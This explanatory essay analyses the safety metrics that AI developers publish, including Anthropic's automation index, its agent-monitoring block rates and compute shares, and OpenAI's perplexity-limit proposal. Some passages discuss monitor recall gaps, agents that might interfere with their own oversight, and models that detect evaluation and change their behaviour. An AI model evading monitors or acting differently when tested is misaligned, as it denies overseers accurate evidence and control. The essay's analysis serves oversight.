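# Safety metrics published by AI developers: voluntary reporting and state monitoring

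## What a safety metric is and who can choose, measure and check it

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence publish figures about the safety of their work. One figure might be the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and another the number of times an AI system did something it should not have done. The companies mostly choose what to count, how to count it and what to leave out. Before relying on such figures as evidence that a company is building AI safely, an outsider needs to know what they measure, who chose them and when, whether anyone outside the company has seen the records behind them, and whether a bad number would have changed what the company did.

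A safety metric is a figure, reported more than once, that is meant to show how safe a developer's systems or practices are. Repetition matters because a single figure can't show a trend, and because a company that stops publishing a figure is expected to explain why. A metric is self-selected when the company being judged chose and defined it. Most of the companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

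Developers publish much of this information in two kinds of document. A system card is a report released with a new model that includes the results of safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, describes tests of the model's safeguards, its conduct when working autonomously, its cybersecurity skills and its behaviour in extreme scenarios. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability. Anthropic (2025) dates the first version of its own framework to September 2023. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, treats both kinds of document as good practice in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but adds that their value depends on the completeness and quality of the information in them. It also notes calls for standardised metrics.

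### What the figures count

Safety metrics can describe effort, process, capability or outcome. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026), a Reuters report, includes an example of each from two days in September 2026. On effort, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. On process, it said that it screens every action its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) take on its main internal platform before the action goes ahead. On capability, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. On outcome, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised more.

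A reader can learn something from each of these, but less than it may seem. The amount spent on safety research does not show whether the research worked. The value of screening every action depends on what the screen catches. The capability figure relates to safety only indirectly, and a high one may be bad news because it means people are doing less of the work themselves.

Outcome figures are probably the best metrics for frequent harms, because they count what people actually care about, but they are weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose a company's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. The company has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). A company that is ten times safer, with a risk of 0.1% a year, has about a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore little help in telling the two companies apart. Ruling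 out the 1% risk with 95% confidence, from the record alone, would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

Smaller incidents happen more often and so provide more data. However, they are evidence about catastrophe only if they share its causes, and the recorded number also rises when a company looks harder for them. Existing collections of incidents are also narrow. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examined the state of reporting, but the database covered tangible harms from AI systems already in use. It left out near misses, which an aviation investigator would most want to see, and had comparatively little on large-scale risks.

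### Four questions and five arrangements

Four questions apply to any safety metric, in AI or elsewhere: who chose it, who measured it, who checked the result, and what followed from a bad result. They overlap with an older account of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI. On that account, outsiders must be able to observe what someone does, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Publishing a number meets only the first of these three requirements.

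Five arrangements are common, and they differ in who chooses, measures and checks the metric. The examples in the table come from *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the measure | Who takes it | Who checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-reporting | The company | The company | Nobody in particular | A hospital announces that most of its doctors hold board certification |
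| Voluntary reporting with outside checks | The company, sometimes with the checker | The company or the checker | A body that the company has invited in | Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices |
| Required self-reporting | Usually the state | The company | The regulator, if it chooses to | Carmakers measure fuel economy and report it to the US Environmental Protection Agency |
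| Required outside audit | The state or a standard-setter | The company | An auditor that the law obliges the company to use | US public companies file audited accounts every year |
| State measurement | The state | A public body, or someone it appoints and directs | The public body | A local health board inspects restaurant kitchens |

The table has no column for consequences because the arrangement does not determine them. A health board may be able to close a dirty kitchen, or it may only post a grade in the window and let customers decide whether to eat there. A company that reports voluntarily could bind itself to stop work if a metric reaches a certain figure, and a law that requires reporting may set no penalty for a bad result.

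The phrase "state-monitored" is unreliable because it could describe required self-reporting, required outside audit or state measurement. An official inspects a restaurant's refrigerator, an auditor examines accounts that a listed company has prepared, and a carmaker sends the agency its own fuel-economy figure. A company that is legally required to report may even still choose what to measure. President Biden's order, since revoked, required AI developers to provide "information, reports, or records" on the training of certain powerful models but, as Kolt and colleagues point out, did not specify precisely what these had to contain. Anyone who proposes that governments should monitor AI safety therefore still has to say who would do the measuring.

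Voluntary arrangements vary just as much. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information before publication. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot fully check METR's assessment.

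### What the company knows

All of this matters more because the public mostly cannot see the evidence for itself. A frontier developer holds the training records, unreleased models, unpublished test results and logs of its agents' actions. Kolt and colleagues describe an inherent information gap between industry and government, and contrast AI with aviation, where regulators have the authority to make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. They also note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind most current AI products.

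The companies say much the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers its figures as a partial remedy and includes a plan to let independent evaluators verify them. These admissions are welcome, but they still leave each company to decide how much of its advantage to give up.

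### The argument that silence gives a company away

A credible economic argument holds that companies' information advantage over outsiders should disappear even without a disclosure law. For example, four companies might have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each knows its own score, but outsiders know only the four scores, not which company has which. If nobody discloses, outsiders treat every company as average, at 60. The companies at 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. Once they do, outsiders know that the silent companies average 40, so the company at 50 has a reason to publish too. Outsiders can then infer that the last company's score is 30. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, disclosure by honest companies would force the others to disclose, and a law requiring disclosure would add costs but little benefit.

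*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) shows that a seller can have reason to disclose the truth even without competition. In its example, a single seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples, knows how many are inside, and may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

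The same year, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a more general version, in which the interested party might be a regulated firm and the listener a regulator. In the proof, a seller can always reveal everything, so no seller will settle for a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a rational buyer who understands the seller's strategy must be right on average, so the estimate cannot be too high either, which means that in equilibrium the seller conceals nothing that matters.

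The result depends on strong assumptions. Sellers must not lie, and checking their claims must cost nothing. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, and must assume the worst if the seller doesn't disclose it. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions in all, including that quality has a single dimension and that buyers will pay for any improvement in it, and nearly all eight fit AI safety poorly.

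When disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold disclose, so outsiders can't tell whether a silent seller is middling or bad. For an AI company the main cost is probably commercial. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions to METR's report make its work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may well be right. If so, outsiders cannot infer bad news from the gaps, and the unravelling argument depends on that inference.

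Another innocent reason for a company's silence is that it doesn't know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes a case where a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is bad can then keep quiet and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. Similarly, an AI company that publishes no figure on some danger may have found something alarming, or it may never have run the test. Requiring companies to publish all their results does not entirely solve this, because it gives them a reason to test less. Dranove and Jin mention a drug company that might do fewer studies of side effects if it had to release every study.

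The audience may also fail to treat silence as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to disclose it. Those players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the people on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Such feedback is hard to get when the event is a catastrophe that has not happened yet. Customers, whose willingness to pay is supposed to drive disclosure, are also only some of the people whom an unsafe AI system could hurt.

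### Three good figures out of ten

A company can mislead without lying or being obviously silent, by publishing some figures and withholding the rest. This is called selective disclosure. Suppose a company tracks ten safety indicators, and each one improves or worsens over the year purely by chance, with even odds and independently of the others. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns, one has no improvements, ten have exactly one, and 45 have exactly two. The remaining 968 have at least three. So the company has about a 95% chance of being able to publish three improving figures in a year when nothing about its safety has really changed.

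A reader who believes that the company tracks only those three indicators will be impressed, since the chance of all three improving by luck is one in eight. Even if things are getting worse overall and each indicator has only a 30% chance of improving, the company will still have at least three improvements to report about 62% of the time. Real indicators tend to move together, which makes selective reporting less dependable than in these calculations, but a company with a long enough list will usually find some improvement to report.

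Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's many facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who knows how many facts there are, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Someone who has never seen the list can't make that correction, so it helps to fix the metrics in advance. If the company has to report the same three indicators again next year, its chance of reporting three improvements by luck alone drops from 95% to 12.5%. A regulator could impose such a list without measuring anything itself, and a company could commit to one now.

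### Goodhart's law

A fixed list of metrics is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. Hospital report cards are a standard example. Publishing death rates should reward good care, but a hospital can also improve its rate by avoiding the sickest patients, and Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that report cards encouraged this. They also describe how firms invest in what the public can see and cut back elsewhere.

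The share of computing power devoted to safety is open to the same pressure, because someone has to decide which research counts as safety. Soni reports that Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, which makes its 6% a conservative figure. A company under pressure to show a higher share could count such work as safety without changing any of its research.

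Recent AI models can distort safety tests because, as Rost notes, they can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Even full access to a model's inner workings and training records does not settle whether it has done so. A company could therefore publish every test score honestly and on a fixed schedule and still give a false picture of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and a government laboratory running the same tests would get the same scores.

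## Anthropic's published figures on AI-led research, agent oversight and computing power

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude carries out, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic argued that the public needs this information while the world considers slowing frontier AI development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged a few days earlier. It expected the figures to change if companies agreed to slow down.

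Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports why Anthropic chose each metric. If AI does most of the work of building more powerful AI, people may stop understanding how dangerous the resulting systems are. Agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents, and could come to make more of the consequential decisions. Computing power is the main driver of AI development and, according to Anthropic, one of its most verifiable inputs.

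Outside researchers had asked for similar information six months earlier. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, mostly capability test scores, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep pace. Anthropic's three measurements are relevant to both questions.

### How much of the research Claude leads

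The first measurement is a prototype that Anthropic calls the R&D Automation Index. Its scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems. Epoch's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how far they thought current AI automates it. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5.

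| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Helps now and then, for example with looking things up or polishing text | Work much as they did before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and put the parts together |
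| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, which implies that at least 64% was at AL3. AL5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

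Estimates of how much work AI does at Anthropic depend heavily on what is counted. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, or 86% of the combined hours. In the same month, Claude led only 26% of the R&D work and did none of it autonomously. These figures can all be true because they measure different things. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the whole range, since a company could quote only the highest figure to impress investors or only the zero to calm a regulator.

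To produce the index, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. AI helped rate the work as well as do it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges several problems, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The records also have gaps. A project will look more AI-led than it was if a researcher steers it in a conversation that nobody writes down, and less AI-led if agents do useful work that nobody mentions.

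Rating errors between AL3 and AL4 matter most because so much of the work is at AL3. If the rating process mistook one in ten AL3 items for AL4 and made no other errors, Claude's true share would be about 19%, not 26%. But a constant error can't easily explain the rise since February. It would also have inflated February's figure, which was under 1%, so Anthropic would have to have had very little AL3 work at the time. For the rise to be badly misleading, something about the measurement, such as how much agents record about their work, would have to have changed between the two dates.

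Epoch published its scale in June, so Anthropic presumably rated the February work afterwards. This allows the same rater to judge both months by the same standard. But Anthropic could also see roughly how the index would turn out before deciding to publish it, which makes the index less convincing than if Anthropic had committed to it in advance.

A rising share of AI-led work doesn't necessarily mean that people are doing less. *When AI builds itself* describes employees using Claude for work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If a team completes 100 tasks led by people and Claude adds 35 clean-up jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the new total (35 of 135), but people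 still lead as many tasks as before. How much this affects Anthropic's index depends on how the index weights small jobs against large ones.

Epoch calls the ratings on its scale "quite subjective" and presents the task list as a first attempt. The list also describes how people do AI research today, but AI systems might make progress by a quite different route, which the list would miss. Some of the tasks may never need automating. For example, AI systems that can communicate directly with each other may not need a memo summarising key results.

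The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures gives a similar result, reaching about 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December. However, those percentages would be the share of work at AL4, where a person still supervises and approves the result, and the index has not yet recorded any work at AL5. The remaining tasks are probably also harder. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude still had large gaps in judgement in choosing goals. The trend could flatten for that reason, but it would be unwise to count on this after a rise of 25 points in six months.

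### What 21,000 blocked actions can mean

The second measurement covers the agents working inside Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic assesses its monitoring by coverage, latency and escalation rate. These are roughly the share of actions a monitor examines, the delay before it does so, and how often it refers something for closer review.

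Anthropic uses two monitoring systems. The online monitor checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and can block it. The offline monitor checks transcripts of the agents' actions afterwards and can detect behaviour that develops gradually or across several agents.

Mint reports that in August the online monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. If the total was close to a billion, that is about 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. In Anthropic's view, individual agents rarely misbehave, but a single decision could have larger consequences as automation increases.

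The first half of that reading needs more than a block rate to support it. To know how often agents tried to do something harmful, one needs two further numbers: the share of blocks that were correct, known as precision, and the share of harmful actions that the monitor caught, known as recall. A "harmful" action here means any action that the monitor ought to block. The relationship is simple:

harmful actions attempted = blocks × precision ÷ recall

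Two very different monitors could therefore have produced Anthropic's figure.

| | Perfect monitor | Poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | About 21,000 | About 21,000 |
| Precision | 100% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 10% |
| Harmful actions attempted | About 21,000 | About 106,000 |
| Harmful actions that went ahead | None | About 96,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked | None | About 10,600 |

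The block rate would be the same if Anthropic's monitor resembled the poor one, though there is no particular reason to think it does. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. If the rate halved by next August, the agents might be behaving better or the monitor might be catching less.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since people could examine a few hundred randomly chosen blocked actions and count how many were rightly blocked. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks, is no substitute. Even the poor monitor blocks only about one harmless action in 94,000, yet half its blocks are mistakes because harmless actions vastly outnumber real problems.

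Recall is harder to estimate, because the missed actions are hidden among a billion others. About one in 10,400 of the actions that the poor monitor let through was harmful. Reviewers would have to check some 31,000 of these, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. A more practical method is to add known harmful test cases and count how many the monitor blocks. This gives a usable estimate, but only for the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

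The number of blocks also doesn't show how serious each one was. An agent that tries to delete the wrong temporary file and an agent that tries to interfere with its own oversight would each add one to the count. Chan and colleagues propose "AI subversion incidents" as a metric. A count of confirmed incidents, sorted by seriousness, would be more informative about the agents than the total number of blocks, even if the count were very small.

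A different problem with the offline system is that people can look at very little of the agents' work. The system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people, or about one flagged transcript in 2,000. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. That is surprisingly many compared with a billion decisions a month, or about 230 million a week. Either the average transcript contains only two to five decisions, or the offline system also covers agents whose decisions aren't counted in the billion. To track these rates from one year to the next, an outsider would need to know which explanation is correct.

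Fifty cases a week may be enough if the automated review sorts well enough to include everything serious. But the number could also reflect how many cases the staff have time to read, and then it would stay at 50 even if the number of serious cases doubled. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck. It would help to know how many of the 50 cases turned out to be serious, and how many serious ones a reviewer would find in a random sample of the other 99,950.

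### Six percent of the computing power, for one week

The third measurement is the share of computing power, or compute, used for safety. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. Infobae lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as kinds of safety work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, interpretability research studies how models work internally, and evaluation tests what models can do and how they behave.

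The 6% and 12% figures have different denominators, so they are not a range of uncertainty around one number. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, describes 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources as going toward "safety monitoring". However, the 6% is a share of R&D compute, and safety research is much broader than monitoring.

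If AI-driven R&D is part of the overall R&D total and Anthropic defined safety the same way for both figures, AI-driven R&D used at most half the compute. At half, it would account for all 6 percentage points of the overall safety share, leaving nothing for safety in the rest of R&D. At a quarter, it would account for 3 points, and the rest of R&D would use 4% of its compute for safety. Yet a few weeks later, Claude was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work.

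One week is a weak sample because compute use can change suddenly. If safety research uses 6 units out of 100 and the company starts a training run that adds 50 units the next week, the safety share falls to 4%, even though safety research still uses 6 units. If instead a training run ends and the total drops to 60, the share rises to 10%. A company that can choose which week to report could truthfully publish any of these figures. A quarterly average, published with the highest and lowest weeks, would be much harder to skew.

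A percentage share also doesn't show the absolute amount of compute. If Anthropic doubled its R&D compute while the safety share fell from 6% to 5%, safety research would have two-thirds more compute than before. Whether this would be an improvement depends on whether the amount of safety work needed grows in step with capabilities, which nobody knows.

Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. It applies a cautious rule to work that serves safety and capability equally. It also notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, so a low share of compute may understate the effort. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic takes its own definition of safety work for granted in making them. Someone who considers pre-release testing an ordinary part of selling a model, for example, would exclude some of the evaluation work and get a lower figure.

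Anthropic's claim that compute is among the most verifiable inputs is more persuasive for total compute than for how it is split between uses. An inspector could estimate the total from chips and electricity use. To check the 6% figure, the inspector would have to know what each computing job was for, which would mean relying on the company's labels or examining the research itself.

### Outside checks and comparable figures

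Anthropic chose and took all three measurements itself, using a borrowed scale for the first. It intends to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics like these. They could re-rate a sample of work records, check a sample of blocked actions and trace what the computing jobs were for, which would deal with most of the doubts about the September figures. How useful this would be to the public would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

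According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described METR's November assessment as separate work that had begun well before this plan. The assessment may have been a missed opportunity to check the third measurement. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it, according to Globaia's summary of METR's findings. If so, the measurement that Anthropic recommended as especially verifiable went unverified when an outside evaluator was already looking at the company's data.

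The consequence of a bad result is clearest for the online monitor, which stops the action. For the other two measurements, Anthropic talks of "giving society an opportunity to decide how to use this information", in a passage Wheatley quotes. If the public learned next year that Claude led 60% of the research, or that the safety share had fallen to 3%, there would be no agreed response. McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its speed of progress, including where the company stands against its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Linking the index to that policy would be a real advance, because a given score could then trigger a definite response.

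Few people have criticised the September figures in detail. The more general complaint is that outsiders see only what developers choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic has promised to publish its metrics regularly and would like other developers to publish comparable ones. Any of them could adopt Epoch's scale, which is public, but for a fair comparison they would also have to agree on which records to rate, how to weight them and who should rate them.

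So far, OpenAI has instead published a measure of how well its models predict text. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes using this measure to compare developers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company for sharing "More than Anthropic did!", in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But readers still can't tell from Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's text-prediction score which company is closer to automating its research or which oversees its agents better.

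## OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. A company would pass a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores with the proposal, although OpenAI acknowledges that the scores give competitors a clearer view of its position.

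Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in a statement on 30 November. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and argue that the condition for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. They ask for shared standards because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone, and they give OpenAI's pause in September as an example.

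OpenAI's models recently began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another, and Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries about how to train models could come as early as 2027. Progress on monitoring would probably be too slow to keep up, which gives him a further reason for urgency. The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. His one example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

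### How the score works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a model, researchers run it over a text and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

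L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

perplexity = e^L

N is the number of tokens, and L is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. OpenAI reports L itself, which it calls log-perplexity, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The loss is their average, 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing the result of a coin toss.

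A model that predicts text well can be used to store it in less space, which is why Pachocki calls models compressors. Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces the compressed size of a 1,000-token text from about 1,430 bits to about 1,100, or by 23%.

The score describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text. Developers then use other methods, such as reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. In Pachocki's view, pretraining creates the underlying intelligence and the later stages draw it out. His post links the scores of OpenAI's models to what those models could do. The two middle columns of the table below are derived from the scores.

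| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model at the latest milestone | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
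| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Unknown; OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

OpenAI took these measurements on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of the training data, according to the Hindustan Times. It chose the code because its researchers rely most on measurements made on it.

The last column of the table records what happened, and as Pachocki says, nobody could have filled it in beforehand. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower score explains the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Anyone choosing a limit today would therefore be guessing which abilities models would have once they passed it.

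The size of a step is also hard to interpret. Part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 on its code would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a fifth if the floor were 0.30. Pachocki warns that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. This is a problem for a limit based on perplexity, because that is the range where the limit would matter.

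### Equal predictions, different scores

Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because the companies' tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, may differ. Suppose two companies test their models on the same text of 1,000 bytes, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 nats for each, meaning the models predict the text equally well. If the first company's tokenizer produces 250 tokens and the second's produces 200, the first model scores 200/250 = 0.80 and the second scores 200/200 = 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, that is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026.

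Dividing by bytes removes this distortion, because the text has 1,000 bytes no matter how a tokenizer splits it. Both models then score 0.20 nats per byte, or about 0.29 bits. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft's own first comparison didn't need the correction because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Microsoft also had permission to use OpenAI's test data, on which its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called that access a special case.

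OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the company's own published curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split code into 5% fewer tokens, an unchanged model's score would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, hiding some real progress after GPT-4. Reporting bits per byte would remove this uncertainty.

It would not help with the choice of test text. OpenAI's code is private, so most companies can't run their models on it. A model trained mainly on code will also do better on a code test than an equally capable model trained more on prose. OpenAI had this problem with its own early models. Because of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their scores on code would be a poor measure of their general abilities.

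Anthropic measured its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese website. Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because one company's code may be more repetitive and have a lower floor. A fall of 0.1 would then not mean the same thing for both.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. Mowshowitz had thought that securities rules might keep Anthropic quiet until 14 December, after its share offering. Microsoft and Anthropic both published figures within weeks of OpenAI, which is modest evidence that one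 company's disclosure can prompt others to publish.

Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. To show this, he compared loss with a general capability score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic uses its own version. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply.

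| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but are far more capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

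Kaplan's evidence also has a weakness, because outsiders can't reproduce the right-hand column. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. But this hardly affects the main point, because OpenAI concedes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

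OpenAI's curve supports Kaplan's view in some years and Pachocki's in others. Mowshowitz notes that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining could miss this shift. Since GPT-5.3, however, the loss has fallen quickly. A perplexity limit would have missed most of what changed up to late 2025 but registered much of what changed in 2026.

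Using perplexity as a yardstick may still be better than limiting computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument in a personal capacity, saying that much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. According to Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. A ceiling at that level would not have affected them.

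### Which way a company would cheat

Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the figure once a limit depends on it, an instance of Goodhart's law. A company approaching the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text, rather than better as is usual, and this is easy to do.

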